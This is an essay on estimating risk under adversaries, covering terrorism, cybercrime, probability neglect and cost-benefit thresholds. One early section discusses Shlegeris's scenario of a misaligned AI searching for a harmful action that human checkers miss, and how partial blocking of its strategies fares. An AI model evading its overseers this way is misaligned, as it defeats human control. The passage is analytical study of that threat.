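The 9% figure depends mostly on the chance of an attack, which is usually the estimate with the least evidence. If that chance were 1% instead of 10%, the overall risk would be about 1%, and if it were 50%, the risk would be about 45%. Testers whom the company pays to break in, and who nearly always manage it, learn a lot about the 90% chance that an attack would succeed, but nothing about how likely an attack is.

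Security work may also distort people's estimates through the cases they see, rather than through imagination. In this example, attackers cause 99% of the failures (0.09 ÷ 0.0909), although only one company in ten ever faces an attacker. A specialist who sees only the systems that failed will find an attacker nearly every time, and might well conclude that most companies face one. This is conjecture, but it would produce the inflated estimates that Schneier complains about.

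### Searching and merely selecting

A bad outcome can also be likely when nobody is trying to cause it. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Shlegeris admits that he confused this situation with one where an adversary is searching for the failure until shortly before he wrote the post.

In his example of a search, an AI system with aims its developers did not intend proposes actions, and ten clever people check them for hidden tricks. He expects the system to find a harmful action that the checkers miss, so he rejects the argument that things will probably be fine because only a small fraction of possible actions would be disastrous.

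He contrasts this with the training that produced the system, which adjusts a neural network until it scores well. Some researchers argue that most of the networks training could produce have unintended aims. Even if they are right, Shlegeris says, training does not search for a dangerous network, and if half of the candidates were safe, the developers would have a 50% chance of getting a safe one. Whether training really favors neither kind of network is a separate question, but the logic is sound. When a process selects an option without seeking out bad ones, the risk depends on how common the bad options are, not just on whether any exist.

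Whether anyone is searching for the failure affects how much a partial fix helps. Suppose 10 of 1,000 options are bad and an engineer removes nine of them. If something picks an option at random, she has cut the risk from 1% to 0.1%. But if an adversary can try every option, she has achieved nothing, because he will find the bad one that remains. Shlegeris concludes that blocking some but not all of a hostile AI's strategies is not much progress at all. That conclusion is too strong if the adversary has a limited number of tries. An adversary who can test 100 of the 1,000 options has about a 65% chance of finding a bad one before the engineer's work and a 10% chance after it.

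The right reply to someone who calls a failure far-fetched therefore depends on whether anything is searching for failures. If there is an adversary, the author of the warning can agree that the failure is strange and answer that somebody is looking for strange failures. The critic then has to show that nobody is searching, that the failure does not exist, or that it is too hard to find. If nothing is searching, they have to argue about what share of the options are bad, and a single well-told example is very weak evidence about that share.

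### Terrorists who read the forecast

Even an analyst who keeps the chance of an attack separate from the chance of success may get both wrong, because the attacker can react to her estimates. Specialists in terrorism have argued about this for years. The US Department of Homeland Security used a formula that reactor engineers would recognize:

risk = P(attack) × P(success if attacked) × consequences.

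Ezell and colleagues defended this approach in 2010. They thought expected losses were a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. They argued that an analyst's probability always depends on what she knows, whether she is assessing terrorists, earthquakes or machinery.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, reply that terrorists, unlike earthquakes, can respond to risk assessments. For example, experts might rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. A terrorist who sees the ranking avoids the top two because the defenders will have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they probably won't work. He chooses the third, so the attacks the experts thought most likely now have no chance of happening. If he instead trusts the experts and chooses whichever attack they ranked first, their prediction will always be correct,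 even if they ranked the attacks at random.

Keeping the assessment secret doesn't solve the problem, as Brown and Cox show with another example. A terrorist can choose attack A, which has a 30% chance of working, or attack B, which has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. The defender can spend her whole budget on defending against B, which would cut the deaths from B to 100,000 but leave A unchanged, or she can split it and cut the deaths from either attack to 200,000. B looks like the terrorist's better choice, so under the standard analysis the defender should spend her budget on B.

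But suppose he can find out beforehand whether B would work. There is a 60% chance that he learns it would, and he goes ahead with it. Otherwise he switches to A, which then has its usual 30% chance. These are the expected deaths:

| Defense | Terrorist cannot test B | Terrorist can test B |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on B | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Split between A and B | 120,000 | 144,000 |

If the attacker can test B, splitting the budget saves 576,000 lives on average, compared with 540,000 for defending B alone. The defender would have made the wrong choice even though her probabilities of 30% and 60% were accurate, because she predicted the attacker's decision from what she knew, while he would act on what he had learned from the test.

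I would draw a narrower conclusion than Brown and Cox sometimes do.

The defender could estimate the probability that the terrorist is able to test B and, based on the table, split the budget if it is above 62.5%. This is an argument for modeling the terrorist better, which Brown and Cox accept that analysts can do. When the defender has no idea what the terrorist can learn, they would recommend the defense with the smallest expected loss under the least favorable assumption, which here also means splitting the budget.

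They also warn against relying on past attacks. In their invented record, attacks of type A succeeded 46% of the time and attacks of type B only 11%, so a defender would strengthen her defenses against A. But elite terrorists succeeded in 50% of their A attacks and 91% of their B attacks, and ordinary ones in 5% and 10%. B was easier for both groups, and looked harder only because the elite had nearly always chosen A. If better defenses now push everyone towards B, each group's success rate roughly doubles. The example is slightly awkward, because it requires elite terrorists to have chosen the less successful attack a thousand times. The same kind of reversal can occur in medical statistics, where there is no adversary. Terrorists pose an added difficulty because they may know about the two groups when the defender does not.

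Brown and Cox exaggerate when they say, citing Tetlock's 2005 book, that expert predictions of what other nations, combatants and political leaders will do tend to be slightly worse than random guesses. Tetlock and his colleagues later scored the forecasts of his proliferation specialists, who did far better than that, even though governments that want nuclear weapons act deliberately and often in secret.

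### The bioterrorism review

Brown had already helped criticize the department's methods in an official review. In 2006 the department finished its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, which ranked 28 disease agents by the danger they posed. Its analysts used an event tree, a diagram that branches from a terrorist's decision to attack through to the casualties, and asked dozens of experts for the probabilities. The department then asked the National Academies to check the work. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) lists mathematical and statistical mistakes that corrupted the results, models far more detailed than the data could support, and basic doubts about how the department represented terrorists.

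Five members of the committee, including Brown, explained the last complaint in a journal article, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They wrote that the department treated a terrorist's choices as though they were equipment failures. They imagined experts using the same method before 11 September 2001. The experts would have given a small probability to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and another to it choosing airliners as weapons, and multiplying the two would have made the danger look insignificant.

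This argument is only partly right. Suppose al-Qaeda had 1,000 combinations of target and weapon to choose from, each able to kill 3,000 people, and was certain to use one of them. Experts who thought them equally likely would give each a 0.1% chance and an expected loss of three deaths. Those losses add up to 3,000 deaths, which is the correct total. But an official who used the individual estimates to decide what to protect would be misled, because terrorists do not choose at random. They look for the combination that suits them best, so its probability is much higher than 0.1%.

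The committee proposed three replacements. In each, analysts enter the terrorists' goals and capabilities and calculate which attack would serve them best, instead of asking experts how likely each attack is. In an appendix to the review, *On the Quantification of Uncertainty and Enhancing Probabilistic Risk Analysis*, Singpurwalla (2008) points out that this is difficult with ordinary game theory because each side has to reason endlessly about what the other thinks it will do. He suggests a decision tree in which the opponents move in turn and analysts revise the probabilities as they go. Singpurwalla is a statistician who strongly favors subjective probability, so even within the review, taking adversaries seriously did not mean giving up numerical probabilities.

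The department thanked the reviewers in its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report* and promised to incorporate what was credible and substantiated. Brown and Cox complained in 2011 that the department was still promoting the old approach.

A model that assumes a perfectly calculating terrorist can mislead too. *In the Opponent's Shoes*, by Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller, reviews research on how terrorists make decisions. Terrorists weigh costs and risks, and they switch targets quickly when security tightens, which supports Brown and Cox. But they don't always choose the targets that would best serve their aims, they rely heavily on rules of thumb, and many have a distorted view of themselves and their enemies. It is sensible to defend against the best attack a model can find, but a particular group may not choose that attack.

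### Why most possible attacks never happen

Computer security offers much more evidence about adversaries, because attacks on computers happen all the time. Security specialists often say that a system is only as strong as its weakest link, which implies that its defenders must block every possible attack. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, attributes to Schneier a similar quip that the only secure computer is one that is unplugged, set in concrete and buried. If every computer user faced an attacker determined enough to try everything, nearly everybody would be hacked every day.

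In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley (2011) asked why this doesn't happen. About two billion people were using the internet at the time, and most were careless. In one survey, 90% used the same password for more than one account. Yet the estimates they found suggested that fewer than 5% of users had an account hijacked each year. The paper later appeared in *Economics of Information Security and Privacy III* (2013), which Schneier edited.

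Their explanation is that most attackers want money and attacking costs money. In simplified form, an attacker who goes after N people earns

profit = N × s × g − C,

where s is the share of attacks that succeed, g is the average gain from a success and C is the total cost. Their best example is a thief who knows that some people use their dog's name as a password. Suppose he researches a million people at $1 each, 1% of them have such a password, and he gets $50 from each of those accounts. He spends $1 million to steal $500,000. Ten thousand accounts are open to him, and he still loses money by looking for them.

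If 5% of people used their dog's name as their password, the thief would make $1.5 million. People with weak passwords are therefore safer when few others share their weakness. Shlegeris argues that the frequency of bad options matters when nobody is searching for them. It also matters here, although the thief is searching, because he has to pay for each try.

Attackers have difficulty identifying profitable victims. Herley supposes that one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and that an attacker needs one attempt in 20 to pay off. The attacker must then find a visible sign that is 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. For comparison, a positive mammogram is only about 14 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it. Getting the money out is also difficult. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need accomplices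 to pass the money on, and each accomplice is useful only once or twice.

The explanation has limits, which Florêncio and Herley acknowledge. It leaves out attackers who want revenge or fame, attackers who know their victim, and persistent, well-resourced groups that pursue one target for months. It also doesn't apply to people whose wealth is easy to see. According to *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, an attacker who puts effort into each victim needs value to be visible and concentrated in a few people. A bank's head office fits that description well. Even for ordinary users, a 5% annual risk would not be small. If the risk stayed the same and each year were independent, about 64% of them would lose an account within 20 years.

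Someone judging a warning can use this research to estimate the 10% in the payroll example. She can ask what an attacker would gain from this particular company, what the attack would cost, and how he would know the company was worth the trouble. She can't answer any of these questions from a demonstration that the attack is possible.

### What cheaper attacks could change

An attack that is rare because it costs too much may become more common when the cost falls. If an AI agent could find each dog's name for one cent instead of a dollar, the thief would spend $10,000 to steal $500,000. Herley counted carefully researched scam messages among the attacks that could not spread widely, because each victim took separate work. AI can now do much of that work, though it is less help in getting around banks that reverse transfers.

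AI could also make attacks more varied. A computer worm repeats the same trick, so a defense that stops it once will usually stop it a million times. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, works out what would happen if every attempt were different. With n layers of defense that each fail with probability p, the chance that at least one of N independent attempts gets through is

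1 − (1 − pⁿ)^N.

Suppose there are ten layers and each fails 43% of the time. Five attempts have about a 0.1% chance of producing a breach, but with a million attempts a breach is practically certain. Twenty-five layers would bring the chance back down to 0.1%. Lohn finds this encouraging, since the attempts have grown by a factor of 200,000 and the layers by only 2.5. But fifteen extra layers of security may be a burden for the people who have to work behind them. Far fewer layers are needed if each is stronger. If each fails only 10% of the time, nine layers are enough to keep the chance of a breach at 0.1% over a million attempts.

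The formula assumes that the layers fail independently, but one stolen administrator's password could open several. It also assumes that attackers learn nothing from failure. In Lohn's worst case, each layer stops an attacker only once, so 25 layers would fall in 50 attempts, as with the clicking bicycle lock. Defenders then have to catch the attacker while he is still learning. In one of Lohn's examples, 100,000 attackers each face 15 layers that take about 20 attempts apiece to break, and the defenders notice 5% of attempts. The chance that any of them gets through every layer undetected is still below 5%.

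Records of software flaws give some idea of how many possible attacks people carry out. The latest count comes from VulnCheck, a company that sells information about such flaws. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, found 495 flaws that attackers were first known to have used in the first half of 2026, or 1.4% of the number published in those months. The figure was 2.7% in late 2023 and, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026), 1.9% in the first half of 2025. The *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) from Flashpoint, a rival firm, has similar numbers, with 21,667 newly disclosed flaws and 239 in active use, or about 1.1%. Working attack code was available for 19% of the disclosed flaws, so attackers seem to leave most of their opportunities unused, as Florêncio and Herley would expect.

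On these figures, cheaper AI-assisted attacks had not raised the share by the end of June 2026. But the share fell because published flaws grew by 45% in six months, partly because AI was finding more of them, while newly exploited flaws grew by 10%. A longer list of unused flaws gives defenders no reason to feel safer. The typical delay between publication and known exploitation also fell, from 120 days in 2025 to 80. In May, Condon (2026) reported for the same company, in *Quantifying 2026 Routinely Targeted Vulnerabilities (So Far)*, that newly exploited flaws were up 59% on the same period of 2025. That is hard to reconcile with Garrity's numbers, even allowing for the different months. With a falling share, it would mean that published flaws had more than doubled in a year.

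Garrity also found that attackers had used only 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, or 1.3%, and he thinks people have overhyped the danger. But his figure tracks whether AI helped find a flaw, not whether attackers used AI to exploit it. He acknowledges that attackers often take months or years to use a flaw, so the share for early 2026 may still rise. The count also stops before the autumn, and even a large increase in attacks since then might not change it, because VulnCheck will still count one exploited flaw if AI lets criminals use an old flaw against a thousand companies instead of ten.

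## Check that probability still affects the decision

An analyst can list the possible failures, estimate how likely each one is, allow for an adversary, and then make a recommendation that ignores those estimates. An official may agree that a city has a 0.5% chance of flooding each year and still demand the same measures he would demand at 5%. This is probability neglect, which means reacting to how bad an outcome is with little regard to how likely it is. Better data won't help the official, because his estimate is already sound. In *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009) distinguish probability neglect from misjudging the risk.

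The legal scholar Cass Sunstein named this fault in *Probability Neglect* (2002). He argues that strong emotions crowd out calculation, so people who can picture the worst case pay little attention to its probability. He says that they respond to differences in probability much less than they should, and that it is not fully rational to treat a 1% chance of harm as nearly equivalent to a 99% chance, or even to a 10% chance. His claim is weaker than Schneier's, because he doesn't say that frightened people act as if the outcome were certain, and he accepts that large differences in probability often change what people do.

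Neglecting probability can also make people too relaxed. Many people sort dangers into "safe" and "unsafe". In insurance experiments, they pay almost nothing to cover risks below some threshold and far more than the expected loss to cover risks above it. In another study that Sunstein cites, 90% of people who were told that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip said they would not wear a seat belt. Over 40,000 trips, that chance adds up to about 1%.

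People can be insensitive to probability for reasons other than fear. Kunreuther and his colleagues found that people offered about the same premium, on average, to insure against a 1 in 100,000 risk as a 1 in 10 million risk. Each person saw only one of the numbers, and few people have any sense of whether 1 in 100,000 is a large risk. To show that emotion makes people neglect probability, an experimenter has to vary the emotion and the probability separately.

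### Electric shocks and arsenic

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, tried to do this. They asked people to imagine an experiment that carried some chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock, or else some chance of a $20 penalty, and to say what they would pay to avoid taking part. Zeckhauser and Sunstein give the median answers:

| What might happen | 1% chance | 99% chance |
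|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

If avoiding a nearly certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance of one should be worth about 10 cents. The median person offered seventy times that. People also overpaid to avoid a small chance of the penalty, but only by a factor of five. The published version of *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) reports a similar experiment that asked people how much money they would want to accept the risk of a shock. Their price was no different for a 1% chance than for a certainty.

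Another possible explanation for these results is that people don't know how to combine a probability with a shock, so they may neglect the probability even when they are calm. McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010) point out in *Valuing Money and Things* that anyone can roughly multiply $20 by 1%, but a shock has no number to multiply.

In *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014) tried to make the two kinds of outcome equal in value. They first asked 40 students in Switzerland what they would pay to avoid various side effects of a drug. A student might say 20 francs for fever and 25 for insomnia. She would then choose between a drug with a 15% chance of fever and one with a 10% chance of insomnia, and separately between a 15% chance of losing 20 francs and a 10% chance of losing 25. The second option is better in both cases, with an expected loss of 2.5 francs against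 3. Students picked the better option 61% of the time for money and 49% of the time for side effects. In a later study, people also paid less attention to the probabilities when the outcomes were side effects. But the side effects still had no numbers attached when the students chose, so this experiment can't rule out the more mundane explanation either.

FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists one attempt to replicate the original paper, from 2018, as failed. The attempt repeated a different experiment from the one on shocks. In the original version, 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favorite film star, and 70% preferred the kiss when they had only a 1% chance of getting their choice, compared with 35% when they were sure to get it. Among more than 7,000 people in the replication, the figures were 47% and 51%, a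 small difference in the opposite direction. This is a good reason not to rely on the paper alone, though it doesn't refute the result about shocks, since hope and fear may work differently.

The arsenic experiment is a better test of fear, because everyone in it considered the same kind of harm. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, asked law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in their drinking water. The risk was either 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million. Half the questions just mentioned cancer, and the others called it "very gruesome and intensely painful" and described it eating away at the internal organs. These were the average answers at Harvard, with medians in brackets:

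| Risk removed | Plain description | Vivid description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $241 ($100) | $250 ($100) |
| 1 in a million | $59 ($25) | $211 ($200) |

Students paid about four times as much to remove a risk ten times as large when the description was plain. When it was vivid, they paid nearly the same for both risks, and the median payment was higher for the smaller one. At $211 each for the smaller risk, a million people would spend $211 million to prevent one expected case of cancer. At $250 each for the larger risk, they would spend $25 million per expected case.

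The vivid description made almost no difference to what students would pay to remove the larger risk. The whole effect comes from the smaller risk, where 19 students read the plain version and 15 the vivid one, so a few high answers could have produced much of it. The students also had to choose from a list that ended at "$800 or more", so anyone willing to pay ten times $200 could only choose that option. An earlier run at the University of Chicago had the same four medians, which supports the result, but Sunstein and Zeckhauser say that its sample was too small for firm conclusions.

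They also cite a larger contrast from a 1998 study, in which Sandman, Weinstein and Hallman compared responses to nuclear waste, which people blame on somebody else, and radon, a natural radioactive gas that seeps into basements. Outrage affected people's responses almost as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk did. Together, these experiments are good evidence that people respond too weakly to differences between small probabilities, but only moderate evidence that fear or anger is the main reason.

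### Why officials have reason to overreact

Even an official who understands the probabilities has to answer to people who may ignore them. McGraw, Todorov and Kunreuther (2011), in *A policy maker's dilemma*, asked 111 Princeton students how much they would blame the government for failing to stop various terrorist attacks. Every attack described would kill the same number of people, whether the terrorists used a hijacked airliner, a truck bomb or a rocket launcher. On a scale from 0 to 6, blame averaged 3.50 for the airliner and 2.90 for the truck, even though the students thought terrorists were more likely to use the truck. A student's rating of how likely an attack was had almost no relation to how much that student would blame the government for it.

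Professionals did little better. In the second study, 293 members of the Decision Analysis Society said which of 14 attacks the government should spend most to prevent. Their field consists largely of weighing outcomes by their probabilities, but their priorities had an average correlation of 0.63 with blame and only 0.23 with likelihood, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The gap was wider among those with doctorates and at least ten years' experience.

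Some of this is defensible. The attacks in two later studies included a livestock disease that killed nobody, a chlorine release that killed 17,500 people, and a nuclear bomb. When harms differ that much, severity should mostly determine the budget unless the likelihoods differ just as much. People's priorities followed severity, but that is weak evidence that they neglected probability. The Princeton result is harder to defend because the death tolls were equal.

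In the fourth study, McGraw and colleagues tested an obvious remedy by showing some people a ranking of the attacks by likelihood. Those people gave the likelier attacks a higher budget priority, while people who had not seen the ranking did not. But the ranking did not affect how much people would blame the government after an attack. The groups had only about 18 people each, so the contrast is suggestive at best. It does fit the Bush administration's experience. Five days after the 2001 attacks, the president said that "no one could have conceivably imagined suicide bombers" doing what they had done. If the study is right, such statements persuade few people to blame the government less.

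McGraw and colleagues conclude that officials may be tempted to prevent the attacks that would bring the most blame. That conclusion needs qualification, because nobody blames an official for an attack that never happens. An official who cares only about her reputation still has a reason to stop a likely attack rather than an unlikely one. On the Princeton figures, the airliner attack brings about 20% more blame than the truck attack, so she should give priority to the truck attack if it is more than 20% likelier.

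The stronger incentive to overreact is that officials spend public money but take the blame themselves. Suppose an official can spend $1 billion to prevent an attack that has a 0.1% chance of happening. If she refuses and the attack happens, she will be blamed, however unlikely it was. If she spends the money and nothing happens, the cost falls on taxpayers, few of whom will notice. She may therefore buy the precaution even when she knows it isn't worth the price. McGraw and colleagues suggest giving some security officials fixed or lifelong terms, as judges have, so that they can make unpopular decisions without risking their jobs. They did not survey any officials, though, and real officials have professional risk analyses to consult.

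### The one percent doctrine

The best-known policy case is the "one percent doctrine", the rule Dick Cheney reportedly laid down in November 2001 that a 1% chance should count as a certainty. The administration's published 2002 strategy argued for acting early against uncertain threats, but it does not include this rule. Cheney's remark comes from Ron Suskind's account of a private meeting, and Suskind made the phrase the title of his 2006 book. Writers who repeat the remark, as Evans does, add no independent confirmation. Cheney was reportedly talking about Pakistani scientists, some sixteen months before the invasion of Iraq, though people often use his remark to explain the invasion. The remark alone can't show that the rule decided any later policy.

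If he said it, whether it was foolish depends on what he meant by a response. Suppose a nuclear attack on an American city would cost $1 trillion. A 1% chance of one is an expected loss of $10 billion, which easily justifies questioning the scientists and watching their contacts. Even a 0.1% chance would justify those steps. But a government that treats the attack as certain could spend up to $1 trillion to prevent it, or start a war that costs more than the $10 billion expected loss. It would also have to treat every other 1% threat the same way, so with a hundred such threats it would prepare for a hundred disasters when it should expect about one.

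### What people believed after 11 September

Even after the September 11 attacks, not everyone expected the worst. For *Sacrificing Civil Liberties to Reduce Terrorism Risks* (2003), Viscusi and Zeckhauser asked Harvard law students in spring 2002 how many people foreign terrorists would kill in the next twelve months. Each student gave a low figure, a high figure and a best estimate, with a one in twenty chance that the true number would be as low as the first or as high as the second. Four students gave figures above a million and were excluded. Among the remaining 90, the median low figure was 0, the median high figure was 2,500 and the median best estimate was 88. Best estimates followed the low figures much more closely than the high ones.

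The students arguably gave the worst case too little weight. Their high figures averaged about 25,700 deaths. A one in twenty chance of that many adds nearly 1,300 to the expected number, but their best estimates averaged only 294. They probably gave the number that seemed most likely rather than an average over all the possibilities. Most of them didn't overreact in daily life either. Letters containing anthrax had killed people the previous autumn, yet 91% said they handled their mail no more cautiously than before.

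But the same survey contains a hint of probability neglect. Viscusi and Zeckhauser also asked whether airports should use a profile that included race and national origin to single out passengers for searches. Students who expected more deaths were no more likely to say yes, but waiting time did affect the answers. Among students whom the profile would not single out, support was 45% when the alternative was a ten-minute wait for everybody and 74% when it was an hour. Some students may have objected to profiling on principle or doubted that it would work, so the result doesn't prove that they ignored the risk. Still, it shows that people who make a moderate estimate of a danger won't necessarily use it when they make a decision.

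A national survey from November 2001 found much more alarming beliefs. *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) reports how likely 973 Americans thought they were to be hurt in a terrorist attack within a year. The average answer was 30.6% among people living within 100 miles of the World Trade Center and 19.7% among everyone else. If a fifth of the population had been hurt, there would have been more than 50 million casualties.

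These averages exaggerate what people believed. Of those living near New York, 44% answered exactly 50%, as did 20% of the others. Fischhoff and colleagues think many of them meant only that they had no idea. Without those answers, the averages would be about 16% and 12%, which is still far too high. Everyone had also just written about what made them angry, afraid or sad about the attacks, then seen and heard news material chosen to strengthen that feeling. When many of the same people answered again a year later, their estimates were much lower.

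The two surveys differ in timing, wording and participants, so they can't show that law students are more sensible than other Americans. People may find it easier to estimate a number of deaths than a small percentage. The surveys do show why inflated beliefs and probability neglect need different remedies. Someone who stays at home because she thinks she has a 20% chance of being hurt needs a better estimate, but a better estimate wouldn't help someone whose decision never depended on the probability.

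### The tenfold test

Anyone can check a recommendation for probability neglect by changing the probability tenfold and asking whether the recommendation changes. Suppose the engineer in New Orleans who puts the chance of a $150 billion flood at 0.5% a year recommends a levee program that would prevent the whole loss for $2 billion a year. Her figures give an expected loss of $750 million a year, so the program isn't worth the money. At 5%, the expected loss would be $7.5 billion a year and the program would be well worth its cost. If she recommends it with equal confidence at both probabilities, the probability isn't affecting her decision.

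An unchanged answer can be reasonable. If the program cost only $100 million a year, she should recommend it at both 0.5% and 5%, because both are above the break-even probability of about 0.07%, the point above which the precaution is worth its cost. The test should therefore try both higher and lower probabilities. At 0.05%, the expected loss falls to $75 million, and she should say no. Someone who opposes a precaution should take the same test with a higher probability, since a person who dismisses a danger at 0.1% may still dismiss it at 1%.

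When the answer doesn't change in either direction, it helps to ask at what probability it would. The engineer can say "somewhere below one in a thousand" without exact arithmetic. A person who can't imagine any probability low enough to change her mind is either neglecting probability or, like the cryptographer who assumes that somebody reads every message, defending a design requirement. Probability can also affect how much to spend. A government might rightly guard its uranium whether the annual chance of theft is 0.1% or 1%, but it should usually be willing to spend more at 1%.

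The test works better if different people see the two numbers. Someone who sees both knows that her answers ought to differ and may adjust the second to look consistent. Even so, Sunstein cites a study in which over 40% of people who saw both options offered the same amount for very different risk reductions. An agency could give half its reviewers a report with the danger set at 1% and the other half the same report with it set at 0.1%, then compare their recommendations. For a danger such as nuclear terrorism, where published estimates differ by far more than a factor of ten, the agency should test a much wider range.

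## Weigh the precaution and choose a decision rule

A probability doesn't tell anyone what to do until they compare it with the price of a precaution. The threshold for that comparison is the break-even probability. If a precaution costs C, the harm would cost L, and the precaution removes a share r of the risk, then

p* = C / (rL).

Take a flood barrier that costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a $100 billion flood:

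p* = 1 / (0.5 × 100) = 2%.

If the chance of that flood during the barrier's lifetime is above 2%, the city should build it. Two engineers who put the chance at 3% and 30% don't need to settle their disagreement, because both estimates justify building. The break-even probability also depends heavily on r, which people who argue about disasters seldom discuss. If the barrier would remove only a tenth of the risk, the break-even probability rises to 10%.

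This helps when nobody can estimate a rare disaster well, since even a wide range of estimates may lie entirely on one side of the threshold. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, gives the example of a cybersecurity rule that costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion. Analysts can't say which part of that range is more likely, but regulators should adopt the rule because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost.

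The method doesn't settle the decision when the break-even probability falls within the estimated range. Engineers who can say only that the chance of a flood is between 1% and 8% don't know whether to build the barrier. They could wait for better data, though a flood may come first. They could also look for a cheaper precaution. A $100 million repair that removes a fifth of the risk has a break-even probability of 0.5%, which is below their lowest estimate, so they can start on it at once.

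### Precautions that create risks

Schneier complained that worst-case thinkers look at the dangers of only one option, and the simple formula invites the same mistake because it treats the precaution as safe. If the precaution has a probability q of causing some other loss M, the threshold becomes

p* = (C + qM) / (rL).

If there is a 1% chance that the barrier will trap water inside the city and cause an equally bad flood, the break-even probability doubles to 4%. Even if the barrier were free, the city should refuse it unless the original risk was above 2%.

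Small risks of this kind can add up. Airport security makes flying slower and more expensive, so some people drive, which is much more dangerous. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, cite an estimate that this causes at least 500 extra road deaths a year in the United States. Over ten years that would be about 5,000 deaths, more than the attacks of 11 September 2001 caused. The estimate comes from a single study, but the effect is hard to dismiss. Precautions that people choose for themselves can also add risk. While a sniper was shooting people around Washington in October 2002, some residents drove long distances to buy gasoline in Virginia. Zeckhauser and Sunstein think that some such precautions almost certainly raised people's overall risk of dying.

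A precaution can also risk a catastrophe. A war to stop an attack may kill far more people than the attack would have. Climate policy is a less obvious case. Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, want the world to stop warming, but they criticize philosophers who treat the remedy as known and fairly cheap. They argue that nobody knows in enough detail what a worldwide energy system without carbon emissions would look like, or how to build one in time. Some measures could carry catastrophic risks, and a harsh policy might bring to power a government that abandons climate policy altogether. This means that q and M are not zero and somebody has to estimate them, not that cutting emissions is a mistake.

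### The price of homeland security

The best-known break-even calculation about terrorism is by John Mueller, the political scientist who put the chance of nuclear terrorism at about one in three billion, and Mark Stewart, an engineer. They estimated that by 2009 American governments were spending $75 billion a year more on domestic security than before the 2001 attacks. Federal agencies accounted for $50 billion of this, intelligence for $15 billion, and states and cities for $10 billion. They later used the same total in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* and called it very conservative, and it does leave out the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

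They assumed that older security measures and a more watchful public removed half of the risk, and that the new spending removed another 45%. For attacks that each do $100 million of damage, roughly what they thought the failed Times Square bomb of 2010 might have done at most, the calculation is

$75 billion / ($100 million × 0.45) ≈ 1,667 attacks a year.

The number falls as the attacks get bigger:

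| Damage from each attack | Attacks needed for the spending to break even |
|---|---|
| $100 million | 1,667 a year |
| $1 billion | 167 a year |
| $5 billion (more than the London bombings of 2005) | 33 a year |
| $200 billion (11 September 2001) | about 1 a year |
| $5 trillion (a nuclear bomb at Grand Central Terminal) | 1 every 30 years |

Mueller and Stewart overstate their result when they write that the new spending would have to protect against all 1,667 of the smaller attacks, or more than four a day. They assume the spending stops only 45% of them, which is 750, or about two a day. That is still absurdly many. At $100 million each, those 750 attacks would do $75 billion of damage.

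It is fairer to add the damage from attacks of different sizes, since a country may face all of them. If the United States had no security and suffered a $5 billion attack every year, another 11 September every ten years and a nuclear bomb every hundred, the expected damage would be $5 billion + $20 billion + $50 billion = $75 billion a year. The new spending would prevent 45% of that, or about $34 billion, less than half its cost.

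Most of that benefit comes from reducing the risk of a nuclear attack, so the result depends heavily on how likely such an attack is. One attack every 30 years is about 3.3% a year, almost exactly what Matthew Bunn calculated, and Graham Allison's estimate is about twice as high. By either estimate, the spending might look worthwhile for the reduction in nuclear risk alone. Mueller and Stewart reply that anyone who believes those numbers should spend the money on preventing nuclear terrorism. I think they are right, because I find it very hard to believe that longer airport lines and more local police removed 45% of the nuclear risk.

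They recommend testing each security measure separately, because some may be worth the money even if the $75 billion total is far too much.

### Comparing terrorism with bathtubs

Mueller and Stewart are less convincing when they compare terrorism with everyday accidents. In the years after 2001, Muslim extremists killed 200 to 300 people a year worldwide outside war zones, while about 320 people a year drowned in bathtubs in the United States. Other writers have compared terrorism with lightning, ladders and lawnmowers.

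In *Terrorism, Lightning and Falling Furniture*, Phillips and Pohl object that these comparisons trivialize the problem. They draw on research showing that people judge a danger by its expected deaths and also by whether they dread it, whether they can control it and whether it could become a global catastrophe. Dread harms the people who feel it, and a government can reasonably spend some money to reduce it, but dread isn't evidence that an attack is likely.

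One stronger objection is that terrorists may attack more often if security is weaker, whereas weaker security wouldn't make bathtubs more dangerous. Another is that the low death toll comes from years when the United States and other countries were spending heavily on security, so we can't tell from it how many people would have died without that spending. Mueller and Stewart reply that terrorism would have to kill about 35 times as many Americans, or more than 3,000 a year, to approach the level of risk that regulators usually call unacceptable. Security may well have prevented some attacks, but for the risk without it to approach that level, it would have to have prevented the equivalent of another 11 September every year.

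The comparison also leaves out the possibility of a very large attack. The number of bathtub drownings is about the same every year, and nobody expects it to jump to 100,000. A terrorist attack that killed 100,000 people would equal three centuries of drownings. If no such attack has happened, past death counts don't include one, even if such an attack is likely enough to account for most of the expected loss.

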